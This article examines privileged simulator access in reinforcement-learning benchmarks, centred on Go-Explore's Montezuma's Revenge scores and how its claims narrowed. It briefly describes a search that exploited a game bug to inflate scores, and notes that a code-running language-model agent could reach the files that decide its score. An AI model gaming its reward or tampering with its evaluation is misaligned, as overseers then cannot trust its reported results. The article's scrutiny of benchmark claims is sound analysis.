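# Privileged access to simulator internals in reinforcement learning benchmark claims

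## What a simulator can reveal and undo

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Real-world trials are slow and errors cause damage, so researchers usually train and score these programs in a simulator, often an emulated video game. Unlike a real environment, a simulator can save its exact state and reload it later, expose its memory, start from any situation and repeat a run exactly. Privileged access means any use of these internals that is unavailable to a player limited to the screen and the controls. Researchers began to argue in earnest about whether benchmark scores that rely on such access should count in November 2018. That month, a team at Uber AI Labs announced record scores on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with Go-Explore, a program that saved and reloaded the emulator's state as it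 searched.

### Agents, games and scores

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the game screen, and chooses an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which in an Atari game is normally the points just won. An episode is one playthrough, from the starting state to the end of the game.

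*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) models the interaction between agent and game in the field's usual way, as a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, p, r⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. An agent's score for an episode is the plain sum of its rewards. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to an action. Such a policy plays closed-loop, because each action depends on the current observation. A program can also play open-loop, running through a fixed list of actions without looking at the screen.

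The simulator's state determines what can happen next, and the observation is the part of that state the agent sees. A single Atari frame does not show which way an object is moving, and many of the games draw some objects only on alternate frames, so researchers commonly give agents several successive frames at once.

Much of the field's testing has taken place in the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, which Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The ALE is built on Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 home console, and lets a program send joystick actions and receive screens and rewards. The console has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory (RAM), and a cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. The screen measures 160 by 210 pixels, and the joystick and button allow 18 actions, including "do nothing".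 A modern computer emulates all this far faster than real time. Another reason to use these games, according to Machado and colleagues, is that an independent party made them, so no researcher could shape the tasks to suit an algorithm.

In many of the games, an untrained agent scores some points by pressing buttons at random and can start learning from those. Rewards are much harder to find in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of chambers full of traps. The first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the player must get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) multiply the chances of those five feats to get the chance of reaching the key, and estimate that random play earns about one reward in half a million steps. If a reward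 takes N exact actions, the time a random player needs to find it grows exponentially with N. Later in the game, hundreds of precise actions can separate one reward from the next.

An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, which is why the game became the standard test of exploration, the ability to find rewards in the first place. Bellemare and colleagues already thought it out of reach in 2012. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reported that well-known algorithms without a built-in bonus for novelty had still scored 2,500 points or fewer and had failed to finish the first level, while human experts averaged 34,900. Some of those algorithms had trained on as many as 22 billion emulator frames, more than eleven years of continuous play at the console's normal speed.

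### Four kinds of access

**State restoration** means saving the simulator's complete state and loading it later to resume play from that point. A player who makes a fatal jump can undo it by reloading and jumping a moment later. Human players benefit from this as much as programs do. Salimans and Chen, who described themselves as novices, recorded a 71,500-point game of Montezuma's Revenge using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes.

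In a game without randomness, a program can also return to an earlier point by replaying the same actions from the start. Loading a saved state restores that point without repeating those actions. Ecoffet and colleagues could have used either method in Go-Explore, and they found that loading cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

**Memory reading** means taking information from the simulator's internal variables instead of from what it displays. In the ALE, this takes one setting. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the software, lists the 128 bytes of RAM on its *Environments* page as a standard observation alongside the colour and greyscale screens. A screen has 33,600 pixels that an agent must learn to interpret, while the memory is 128 numbers between 0 and 255. If one of those numbers identifies the current room, a program that reads it can tell two similar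 rooms apart without learning to see the difference. According to the Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, version 0.7.0 of September 2021 also added a function for writing to memory, and one suggested use is altering a game's dynamics.

**Arbitrary reset** means starting an episode from a chosen state instead of the normal starting state. Salimans and Chen built their training method on it. They first placed the agent right in front of the key, one jump away from a reward. Once it made the jump reliably, they moved the start back in stages, so that the agent had only a short new stretch to learn each time. The start moved to halfway up the ladder, then to the near side of the skull, then to the rope, and so on back to the normal starting state.

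They measured the benefit of this on a toy problem, a walk of N steps along a cliff where any wrong action sends the agent back to the beginning. An agent that always starts at the first step needs on the order of 2^N random steps to reach the reward. Moving the starting point backwards from the goal reduces the total to the order of N². Their method needed a recorded game to supply the starting states, so its advantage comes partly from the demonstration and partly from the ability to reset the simulator to those states.

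Arbitrary reset does not always favour the agent. Some evaluators have started test games from positions sampled from human play, to see whether an agent copes with situations it did not choose. Machado and colleagues point out that a full game of Pong is worth 21 points, and an agent that starts partway through may be unable to reach that score.

**Fixing the randomness** means making the simulator deterministic, so that the same actions from the same state always give the same outcome. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness of its own, and the early ALE started every game in an identical state. Machado and colleagues use an algorithm they call the Brute to show how far a program can get by exploiting this determinism alone. The Brute keeps a tree of every history it has played, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random deviation. Because nothing varies, it only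 has to try a sequence of actions once to know exactly what that sequence earns.

After 50 million frames the Brute averaged 1,432 points on Space Invaders, against 673 for DQN, the neural-network agent that had made the ALE famous. On Asterix it led by 6,909 to 3,501. It beat DQN on only those two of the five games compared and lost badly on some others, scoring 1.1 points on Freeway to DQN's 32.2. Memorising therefore doesn't work well on every game, but on some it was enough to outscore serious learning methods.

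The Brute is hard to classify under any definition of privileged access. It used only the ordinary controls and called no special function, but its world started identically every time and registered every button press on the exact frame, which no human player can count on. Later versions of the ALE add randomness by default through sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. A researcher now has to restore repeatability deliberately, either by switching off the repeats or by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random sequence, so that the same repeats occur in every run. The example program on the Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface* page sets the seed to 123 in a single line.

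### What a saved state contains

When the ALE saves a game, it copies the contents of RAM, the processor's registers and its address counters. It does not need to copy the game's code, which never changes. Machado and colleagues note that although the emulator also has registers and timers, the 128 bytes of RAM and the joystick input are together enough to infer the next emulator state. A complete record of a moment in Montezuma's Revenge is therefore much smaller than an image of the screen, and a program can store a great many of them.

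Reading a game's memory gives an agent information that the screen doesn't show. Someone who has the contents of the RAM and knows the game's code can work out what any action will do next, which isn't possible from the screen alone.

Sticky actions complicate the matter because their random numbers come from the ALE's own software, so a copy of the emulated console leaves them out. The ALE therefore has two kinds of save function, both described in *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018). `cloneState` copies the environment without its random number generator, and the manual calls the result suitable for planning. `cloneSystemState` includes the generator, and the manual recommends it for storing a run but not for planning.

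Suppose the player is walking right, one frame from the edge of a platform, and has to jump now. By default, the environment repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. If a researcher restores a copy without the random number generator a hundred times and presses jump each time, the player will jump on time in about 75 tries and take another step right in about 25. These tries give a fair sample of the jump's value. If the copy includes the generator, all hundred tries have the same result. A search that uses this kind of copy can discover which presses the environment will override and plan around them. The plan works for one particular sequence of random numbers, and is as brittle as a memorised list of actions in a game with no randomness.

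Current versions combine the two functions into one, `cloneState`, with a switch called `include_rng`. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, a Python wrapper around the ALE, the switch is off by default, and a comment warns that restoring such a copy will not give an identical environment. Even with the switch on, the copy is incomplete when the wrapper is set to hold each action for a random number of frames, because the wrapper draws those numbers from a second generator that the save function does not copy.

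When a simulator has randomness switched on, saying that an experiment "restored the simulator's state" is ambiguous, because the restored copy may or may not reproduce the same random events. This ambiguity doesn't affect Go-Explore, because Ecoffet and colleagues ran its search in a deterministic emulator, without random repeats.

### Who uses the access, and when

Readers take a benchmark score as evidence of what an agent could do on a task where nobody can reload a saved state, read hidden state or start partway through. If privileged access replaced a skill that the benchmark was meant to measure, the same score supports a weaker conclusion.

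The effect of simulator access on a benchmark claim depends heavily on when the access took place and who used it. Salimans and Chen used the simulator's save function during training to start thousands of their agent's games from the middle. The finished policy plays from the normal start and sees only the screen, so it still runs without the save function. This access raises a question about how the agent acquired its skill. Ecoffet and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between tasks that require randomness only during testing and tasks that also require it during training, and they limit their claims to the first kind.

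An agent can also depend on simulator access while it is being tested. Before each move, planning algorithms run the emulator forward from the current state, compare the outcomes, return to that state and then act. They cannot choose a move without a simulator. The ALE has supported planners from the start, under separate rules that let them use the emulator but give learning agents no model of the game. Access to the emulator does not guarantee a good score. UCT, a widely used planning algorithm, scores 0 points on Montezuma's Revenge even with this access, because there are too many possible states to search.

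Researchers choose both of those and can declare them, but an agent could also reach the internals without anyone's permission. An Atari agent has little opportunity to do so, since none of its 18 actions saves a game or opens the memory. However, an older text interface to the ALE, which the maintainers removed in 2021, took emulator commands and joystick moves as numbers in the same slot: 2 meant up, 43 saved the state and 44 loaded it. Only the researcher's list of allowed numbers kept the agent from controlling the emulator. A language-model agent that can write and run its own code has a far wider range of actions, and the files that decide its score may be on the same machine.

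## What Go-Explore did and what it claimed

The Go-Explore team was open about its use of the emulator. The program reloaded saved states during the search and also started later training games from saved states. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) announced the first results on 26 November 2018, reporting an average of 469,209 points. The best earlier algorithm had averaged 11,347.

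That earlier algorithm, Random Network Distillation, is a form of intrinsic motivation, which gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations it has seldom met. Intrinsic motivation was the usual approach to games with rare rewards. Lehman and colleagues suspected that it failed because agents lose track of promising places they have already found, a problem they call detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then wanders east and explores all of that maze. Unexplored passages remain in the west, but the agent has already used up the bonuses on the way to them, and later training has probably overwritten what its network had learned about the route.

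Ecoffet and colleagues also described a problem they call derailment. Agents usually explore by mixing random actions into what they already know how to do, but those random actions also make it harder to reach the place worth exploring. An agent that strays on 1% of its steps will complete an exact 300-action route only about one time in twenty.

Both explanations were hypotheses. Go-Explore's remedy is to record every distinct place the program has reached, return to one of them without taking any random actions, and only then explore.

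### The exploration phase

The first of Go-Explore's two stages, the exploration phase, builds an archive of cells. A cell is a group of similar game states that the program treats as one place to return to. For each cell, the archive stores the full list of actions that led there from the start of the game, the length of that list, the score at that point and a saved emulator state. The archive starts with only the opening state. The program then repeatedly chooses a cell, returns to it, explores from it and updates the archive.

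The definition of a cell determines which places count as new. If cells are too broad, new places are counted as old ones and the program stops making progress, but if they are too narrow, the archive fills with near-copies of the same moment. In the version without game knowledge, the program shrinks each screen to a picture 11 blocks wide and 8 high, in eight shades of grey. Each block averages roughly 15 by 26 screen pixels, and moments that produce the same shrunken picture share a cell.

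"Without game knowledge" needs qualification because, although nobody told the program what the shapes on the screen meant, the team chose the picture's dimensions and number of shades by trying many combinations. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), the later account of the work in *Nature*, tested a fixed cell tuned for Montezuma's Revenge on eleven difficult Atari games. The search did well on that game and one or two others, but much worse on most of the rest, often catastrophically. The 2021 results instead used a procedure that adjusts the picture automatically during the search.

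The version with game knowledge defines a cell by the player's position on a grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares, the room, the level, and the rooms where the player found the keys they are holding. The definition includes keys because the player needs them to open some doors. The program works all of this out from the screen instead of reading it from memory.

To choose a cell, the program gives each one a weight and draws at random in proportion to the weights. For Montezuma's Revenge without game knowledge, the 2019 settings amount to

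weight = 1 + 0.1/√(times chosen) + 0.3/√(times seen),

with a small constant that keeps the fractions finite when a count is zero. A cell that the program has seen once and never chosen gets a weight of about 4.5. A cell that it has seen 10,000 times and chosen 100 times gets about 1.01. The program is therefore more than four times as likely to pick the fresh cell, but it never rules out the old one.

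Game knowledge changes these weights a great deal. A cell's weight rises by 10 if the archive has no cell at the same location with more keys, and by smaller amounts if the archive lacks its horizontal or vertical neighbours. The program then divides the weight by ten for each level the cell is behind the furthest level reached. The researchers' knowledge of the game therefore guides both how cells are defined and how the program chooses where to explore next.

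The program returns to the chosen cell by loading the emulator state saved there. It then explores by taking random actions for 100 training frames. The program acts only on training frames, which are every fourth frame the emulator produces, so 100 of them last just under seven seconds at the console's normal speed. On each one, the program repeats its last action with 95% probability and otherwise picks a new action at random. A press therefore lasts more than a second on average, long enough to move the player some distance. These repeats are part of the program, unlike sticky actions, which the environment imposes. In Montezuma's Revenge, exploration also ends if the player loses a life.

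When the burst reaches a cell that is not in the archive, the program adds it. If the cell is already there, the program keeps the route with the higher score, or the shorter one if the scores are equal. A better route also resets the count of how often the program has chosen the cell, because arriving with more points or in less time may open up new possibilities.

Finding a better route to one cell does not improve the stored routes to cells further along. Suppose the archive holds a route from the start through cell B to cell C, and the program finds a better route to B. The new route may reach B in a slightly different state, with an enemy in another position, and the old actions from B to C may then kill the player. The program keeps the old route to C until it finds a better one by exploring.

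This phase uses no neural network and learns no policy. It progresses only through random button presses, a record of where they led and the ability to go back. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the version without game knowledge 100 times, for 1.2 billion game frames per run. The average run visited 35 rooms. Fifty-seven runs finished level 1, and one of those also finished level 2. Random Network Distillation had averaged 22 rooms with a trained network, but it had to cope with randomness while it learned. With game knowledge, Go-Explore used half as many game frames, found 238 rooms on average and finished at least seven levels in each of 50 runs.

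### The treasure-room bug

Each level ends in a treasure room full of gems worth 1,000 points each. The game normally moves the player to the next level after a short time. The search found a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", in which a particular sequence of actions keeps the player in the room indefinitely. New gems keep appearing, so a program that searches for high scores is rewarded for staying.

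In 51 of the 57 runs that finished level 1, the highest-scoring route exploited the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before the next phase by discarding every route that ended on a lower level than the furthest one in the archive. A player caught in the bug can never leave the treasure room, so a route that reached the next level cannot have triggered it in the previous one. The filter requires knowing which level a route has reached, so even the version without game knowledge used some, although here that knowledge lowered scores.

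The filtering applied only to the routes the team chose for training, so the exploration phase's average score of 57,439 without game knowledge probably still includes points from the bug. In the version with game knowledge, none of the highest-scoring routes triggered the bug, because the strong preference for the furthest level drew the search away from earlier treasure rooms.

### The robustification phase

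Each run of the exploration phase produces a list of joystick actions that works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time. Most Atari games move their hazards on a timer, so if the game starts a few frames late, a jump that used to clear a skull may land on it. The robustification phase uses these lists to train a policy that chooses actions based on the screen and can cope when the game unfolds differently.

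It does this with the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen first presented in July 2018. The algorithm starts an agent near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point back in stages. The agent is a neural network trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. The starting point moves back once the network equals or beats the demonstration's score from that point in a set share of attempts. That share was 20% in the original version, and Ecoffet and colleagues lowered it to 10%.

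The network is rewarded for its own game score rather than for matching the demonstration, so it can outscore the demonstration. Salimans and Chen's agent had reached 74,500 points, 3,000 more than the recorded human game it learned from. Go-Explore replaced the human player with its exploration phase, which can produce as many demonstrations as computing time allows.

Training on a single demonstration that finished level 1 was unreliable, succeeding in only 40% of attempts. Ecoffet and colleagues then took the best bug-free route from each of the 57 successful runs and sorted 50 of these routes into five groups of ten. For each training game, the modified algorithm picked one of the ten routes at random. All five training runs succeeded. The environment included sticky actions and no-op starts, in which the agent must do nothing for a random number of steps up to 30, so the network learned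 to handle both. Training took an average of 4.35 billion game frames and 2.4 days per run, considerably more than the search.

Robustification relies on privileged access too. The pseudo-code in the 2021 paper has a function, `RestoreDemo`, that sets the emulator to a chosen step of a demonstration before a training game begins. The network has a form of memory, which would be empty if the network started in the middle of a game. The program therefore first replays a short stretch of the recorded actions with randomness off, then gives the network control and turns randomness on. Training Go-Explore without state restoration would require replacing this procedure as well as the loading of cells during exploration.

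Starting in the middle of a game can also be a handicap. The Atari game Pitfall has 255 rooms, only 32 treasures and many small penalties. Some rooms look almost identical but require different actions, so the player has to remember how it got there. A network that has just started from a saved state has not seen the earlier rooms. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why all five attempts to train on full-length Pitfall routes failed. Those routes came from a search that averaged 70,264 points. When the team limited the demonstrations to the first half of the playing time, which scored about 36,000 points, training succeeded, and the policies averaged 59,494.

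The finished policy has no privileged access in its final test. In the 2019 paper, the team tested 10 to 50 saved versions of the network from each training run and picked the best. They then tested that version again and reported only the second result, so a lucky first score would not inflate the figure. The retest included at least five games for each number of no-ops from 0 to 30.

### The scores and their test conditions

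The team revised its results several times in the weeks after the announcement and again in two papers. In every row of the table below, Go-Explore explored in a deterministic emulator and returned to cells by loading saved states. The rows differ in how much randomness the policy faced during robustification and the final test. All figures are averages, and the Pitfall scores come from the version with game knowledge.

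| Source | Randomness in robustification | Randomness in the test | Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, with game knowledge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, 26 November 2018 | No-op starts | No-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 | Over 21,000 |
| Note of 3 December 2018 | No-op starts | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Note of 12 December 2018 | Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
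| Ecoffet and colleagues, January 2019 | No-op starts and sticky actions | No-op starts and sticky actions | 43,763 | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2021 | Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 43,791 | Over 1.7 million | 102,571 |

The two columns for Montezuma's Revenge differ so widely partly because the game has only three distinct levels, and every later level is nearly identical to the third. A policy that can finish level 3 can keep finishing near-copies of it and collecting points. The demonstrations with game knowledge in the 2019 paper stopped at the end of level 3 and scored between 35,200 and 51,900, but the policies trained on them finished 49.7 levels on average. Many of those games ended only because they reached a limit of 400,000 game frames, a little under two hours of play. With the limit removed, the best run lasted 28.7 hours and reached 18,003,200 points, against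 a human record of 1,219,200. The average of 666,474 is about fifteen times the average of 43,763, but it does not represent fifteen times as much exploration.

The averages with game knowledge are also imprecise. The 666,474 figure comes from five training runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 461,016 to 915,557. The original figure of 469,209 falls inside that range, even though it came from an easier test.

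### How the claim narrowed

The title of the November announcement called Montezuma's Revenge solved, meaning that the policies reliably finished all three distinct levels. The announcement said that Go-Explore had advanced the state of the art on the game by two orders of magnitude. The average score improved on that of Random Network Distillation by a factor of 41. Without game knowledge, the policies averaged 35,410, slightly above human experts' 34,900. The announcement also described loading saved states as an optional way to make the program faster.

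The test used no-op starts, the usual source of randomness in Atari experiments since at least 2015. These delay the start of play by a random amount, which is enough to stop a single memorised list of actions from working. But the game is deterministic after the delay, so a policy can still learn to depend on events happening on exact frames. Machado and colleagues had recommended sticky actions in 2017 because they add uncertainty throughout the game.

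Many readers wrote in about this. In a note on 3 December, Lehman and colleagues said they had not known that the field was moving away from no-op starts. They tested their existing networks with sticky actions and no further training. The average score with game knowledge fell by 85%, from 469,209 to 72,543, and the average without it fell by 45%. Both remained above 11,347, so the policies kept some of their skill under the harder test. But most of the headline score had depended on the game registering each action exactly when the policy chose it.

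The same note distinguished between requiring randomness only in testing and requiring it in training as well, which the announcement had not done. The team now claimed the record only for the first case. They had not tested Go-Explore on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that required randomness during training, and they wrote that Random Network Distillation still held the record there. They believed that most researchers, themselves included, had not thought about the difference before, and that the field should have a benchmark for each case.

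The Go-Explore team made some concessions but stood by the announcement's claim that no algorithm had ever scored above zero on Pitfall. Readers had pointed to two papers reporting positive scores, but to the best of the team's knowledge, both had tested their agents in a fully deterministic game. The team believed that the benchmark allowed deterministic training but required some randomness in the test.

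By 12 December the team had repeated the robustification phase with sticky actions switched on. The average score with game knowledge recovered to 281,264, about 60% of the original figure. Without game knowledge, the average was 33,836, slightly below the human expert average that the November score had exceeded. The January paper reported an average of 43,763 without game knowledge (confidence interval 36,718 to 50,196), again above the human expert average.

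Ecoffet and colleagues say in the introduction of that paper that all of its claims about solving the game and setting records assume that deterministic training is allowed. They compared Go-Explore with more than twenty other algorithms that had also been tested with some randomness, and noted that most of these had faced randomness throughout training as well. The comparison is therefore fair in how the agents were finally tested, but not in how they were trained.

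Ecoffet and colleagues applied a stricter testing standard in their 2021 *Nature* paper. They called no-op starts deprecated and, when working out the previous record for each game, excluded any result that relied on them alone. Their own scores from November 2018 would not have qualified. DeepMind's Agent57 had just beaten average human scores on all of the standard Atari games, but the paper listed it separately from the other records, on the grounds that its test conditions were easier and mostly deterministic.

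The 2021 version averaged 43,791 without game knowledge and over 1.7 million with it, against a previous record of 11,618. These scores still came from a search that restored saved states in a deterministic emulator, and the paper's heading for the Atari experiments is "Learning Atari with state restoration". The paper reports separate, lower scores for a version that returns to cells by playing its way there, using a goal-conditioned policy, which is told which place to reach.

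## The case that the access is legitimate

The Go-Explore team considered its use of the emulator legitimate. It argued that most agents will learn in simulators anyway, and that declining to use a simulator's capabilities makes the problem harder for no benefit. If deterministic simulators let researchers solve problems that nobody could solve before, Lehman and colleagues asked in their note of 3 December 2018, "Why wouldn't we want to do that?"

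### Two problems that share a benchmark

The defence rests on a distinction between problems that require randomness only in testing and problems that require it in training as well. Lehman and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a robot that finds survivors after a natural disaster. Its engineers can train it in a simulator, where they control the randomness, and they need the finished robot to work reliably. In the second kind, no simulator is available, so the agent has to learn in the real world, where it meets randomness from its first step.

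Montezuma's Revenge could stand for either problem, and people disagreed about which one the benchmark's rules implied. One critic argued in 2018 that researchers had introduced sticky actions specifically to stop algorithms from exploiting a deterministic game. On that reading, Go-Explore's search does what the rule was meant to prevent. Joost Huizinga, a member of the Go-Explore team, replied that the purpose was to stop neural networks from overfitting to a deterministic game, and so to make the finished policies more robust. If he is right, an algorithm that ends with a robust policy satisfies the rule however it began.

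### Turning randomness off and on again

Lehman and colleagues expected most applications of reinforcement learning to require a simulator for the foreseeable future, and added that nearly all simulators can be made deterministic and resettable. This is plausible, since fixing the random seed makes the events repeatable. Ecoffet and colleagues later went further and wrote that the inner state of any simulator can be saved and restored. In practice, it is easy to save an incomplete copy, as the Atari wrapper with two random number generators shows.

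Several readers objected that randomness can't be turned off in real domains. The team answered that Go-Explore turns it back on after the search, for robustification and the final test. For a robot, engineers would then use existing techniques to transfer the policy from the simulator to the real machine. One such technique, domain randomization, varies features of the simulator such as friction and lighting so that the policy learns to tolerate differences.

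This answer assumes that the search has found something worth making robust. A reader questioned that assumption using poker as an example. If the seed is fixed, the same cards come up in the same order every time, so the search will identify winning hands without learning how to play. Shuffling the cards afterwards doesn't help much, because the demonstration contains no poker skill to build on. Huizinga accepted the point and suggested running the search with several seeds to collect examples from different situations, but said he didn't think poker was the best domain for an algorithm like Go-Explore.

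Sticky actions are a much milder kind of randomness. They disturb the timing of a jump but leave the ladders, keys and doors where they were, so a good route stays good. The team's argument is convincing when randomness makes a plan harder to carry out, as it does here, but much weaker when randomness determines which plan is good.

### When only the finished policy matters

The team also argued in the January 2019 paper that someone who wants a reliable robot has "no principled reason to care" whether its training began in a deterministic simulator.

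This seems right for someone who is going to use the policy, because a good test will show whether the robot finds survivors. But the test has to resemble the conditions of use. The November 2018 networks looked far better when tested only with no-op starts than they did a week later under sticky actions.

Hardly anyone needs a program that plays Montezuma's Revenge, though. Researchers worked on the game because they hoped an algorithm that explored it well would explore other things well too. For that purpose, the benchmark measures the algorithm, and the way it arrived at the policy is part of the result. Go-Explore's score is encouraging evidence for a researcher with a traffic simulator, who will have the same access. It is much less informative for someone who wants to know how an agent could learn a game with as little practice as a person needs.

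The score is also a poor guide for robots that learn on physical equipment, where resets are difficult. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot learning without regular scene resets, finds that resetting the scene less often directly reduces how efficiently robots learn from interaction. A robot arm can return to its standard position without human help, and doing so between tasks improves training. Restoring the objects around it is harder, and if the robot leaves them in an unrecoverable state, it may stop receiving any useful learning signal. No laboratory could restore real objects as often as Go-Explore's search reloads the game.

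### Restoring as a faster replay

Lehman and colleagues listed three ways to return to a cell, from most to least efficient. A program can load a saved state if the environment allows it, replay the recorded actions if the environment is deterministic, or train a goal-conditioned policy to return if the environment is random. They chose the first for Atari and said that access to the emulator "just makes it faster".

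In a deterministic game, loading a saved state and replaying the actions that led to it put the program in exactly the same position, so it can discover the same cells either way, but replaying uses more frames. If the route to a cell takes t frames and the exploration afterwards takes k, replaying uses t + k frames and loading uses k. With bursts of 100 training frames, exploring from a cell 900 frames into the game uses ten times as many frames by replaying as by loading. According to the announcement, the overall benefit of loading was a factor of 45 for solving the first level.

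Replay uses only the ordinary controls, so it avoids objections to the save function. Objections to determinism still apply, because replay works only if the same actions always produce the same results in the game.

Once the environment is random, loading a saved state still returns the program to the same cell every time, but replaying the recorded actions may not. Suppose sticky actions are on and a recorded route changes action 50 times. Each change takes effect on the intended frame with probability 0.75, so the whole sequence repeats exactly with probability 0.75^50, or about one in 1.8 million. Many of the delays would be harmless, so the chance of reaching the same cell is higher, but replaying a long route through dangerous rooms will probably fail.

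Ecoffet and colleagues give an example of the trouble that saving progress during a search can cause. A robot has to cross a busy highway, and the traffic is different in every episode. There is no reliable way to cross the road on foot, but there is a safe overpass some distance away. A search that saves its progress will probably get across the road anyway, because it can retry from each saved point until it gets a lucky move.

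Suppose, for illustration, that the crossing takes ten moves and each succeeds half the time. A program that saves after every successful move needs about 20 single-move attempts to get across. If it has to start over after every failure, it needs an average of 2^10, or 1,024, runs to get across once, and its next run is no more likely to succeed. Saving makes the search look successful without making the route any safer. The direct route is also shorter than the overpass, so it replaces the safe route in the archive, and robustification may then require a policy that cannot exist.

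A program that had to travel back to each cell under new traffic would detect the problem. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, it could record how often it reached each cell and avoid replacing a dependable route with a lucky one. They also suggest keeping state restoration but running the search under many random seeds and looking for routes that pass through the same cells each time. They leave both ideas for future research and report that unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their own experiments.

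In a random environment, then, the claim that restoring is only an optimisation depends on the third method, the goal-conditioned policy. The team had not tested one in November 2018. Readers said the burden of proof lay with the team, because a policy normally needs many examples to learn a route and a newly discovered cell offers perhaps one. The later version, which returns to cells by playing, scores lower but supports Ecoffet and colleagues' statement that restoring "is not a requirement". Other researchers have treated the difference as more than a matter of speed. *When to Go, and When to Explore* (2022), a study of what agents gain by exploring after they reach a goal, adopts the policy-based method as the more generic one, because restoring needs an environment that can be set to an arbitrary state.

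### The comparison with learning algorithms

The announcement compared Go-Explore with reinforcement learning algorithms that had no saved states to return to. Some readers considered this misleading because a program that can reload the emulator has, in effect, an exact model of the game, which would put it among the planning algorithms.

Jeff Clune, a senior author, replied that researchers had already tried planners with this access, and that the planners had failed on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. That left the learning algorithms as the strongest competition available. Huizinga added that an algorithm that can train with randomness can also be used where a deterministic simulator is available, so the earlier records remain valid entries in the easier category.

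Huizinga's reasoning justifies calling Go-Explore's score a record for deterministic training, but it does less to justify the size of the lead, because the earlier algorithms were built for harder conditions and made no attempt to exploit the easier ones. One critic argued that researchers would already have produced stronger planning results if they had thought it fair to use the emulator this way. A little evidence supports this. Another reader reported 14,900 points from a 2016 student project that combined search with rules written for the game. That is more than Random Network Distillation's average, though well below Go-Explore's.

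It is more reasonable to compare the finished network with learning algorithms than to compare a planner with them, because the network no longer needs the emulator to choose a move and a planner does.

### Practice in games, sport and robotics

People use something like privileged access when they practise. Video game players who want to finish a game quickly save just before a difficult passage, reload until they have mastered it, and then attempt the whole game. A baseball player may face five or six pitches in a game but can hit 200 in a row in a batting cage, and nobody discounts the player's hits in the next game because of that practice.

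The comparison with sport supports arbitrary reset better than it supports determinism. A batting cage lets the player repeat a kind of situation, but the pitches and the player's movements vary a little each time. Reloading a saved video game is much closer to what Go-Explore does.

Recent work in robotics supports the same point. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, describe exploiting simulator resets as "a natural idea". Their system, OmniReset, starts training episodes with the gripper away from the object, next to it, or already grasping it, or with the object almost in place. To create the almost-in-place starts, the program puts the object at its goal and dislodges it with small random forces. The policy learned to finish the task from nearby first and from further away later, much as in the backward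 algorithm, although nobody had set that order.

OmniReset also reads the simulator's internal state. One policy trains on the exact positions of objects, and a second policy then learns to imitate it from camera images. On a real robot, with no further training there, the second policy succeeded in 85% of attempts at inserting a peg, 56% at screwing in a table leg and 15% at inserting a drawer. A policy trained by imitation on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in about 2% of attempts at each task. The camera-based policy had inserted the drawer in 84% of simulated attempts, so simulated scores can be a poor guide to real performance.

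Other robotics papers also treat choosing starting states as an ordinary design decision. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) calls their distribution a "key lever". *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) cites Go-Explore and the backward algorithm as showing that resetting to intermediate states can make difficult exploration tractable. Its method trains in up to about a million simulations at once and favours starting points from which the policy sometimes succeeds. On a task where a robot arm threads a nut onto a bolt, the method reached 70% success at the largest scale, against 6% when starting points were drawn uniformly.

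None of this supports searching in a deterministic world. Yin and colleagues randomized friction, mass and other physical properties while training the policies they transferred to the real robot.

The robotics papers also differ in where their tests begin. In simulation, Yin and colleagues report success from starting points that require the robot to complete the whole task. *A Balanced Data Diet* draws new test starts from the same distribution as its training starts, which for assembly tasks includes some with the part already in the gripper or close to its destination. Its 70% success rate is therefore an average over easier and harder starts, and may differ from the rate on the complete task.

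## The case that the access changes the problem

Go-Explore's critics argued that a program with resets faces an easier problem than the earlier Atari agents did, so its score does not belong in the same ranking. This objection is compatible with resets being useful. Many of the critics made it in an online discussion of the announcement in late 2018, where members of the team replied. Most of the commenters used pseudonyms, so readers could not judge their credentials. Some of the same points later appeared in papers with named authors.

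### Planning or learning

The announcement presented Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall as a grand challenge in deep reinforcement learning. One commenter replied that Go-Explore had not met that challenge because it was not a reinforcement learning algorithm as everyone in the field understood the term. A reinforcement learning agent normally has to learn how its environment works by acting in it, whereas a program that can reload the emulator effectively starts with an exact model. On this view, Go-Explore's exploration phase is planning and its robustification phase is imitation.

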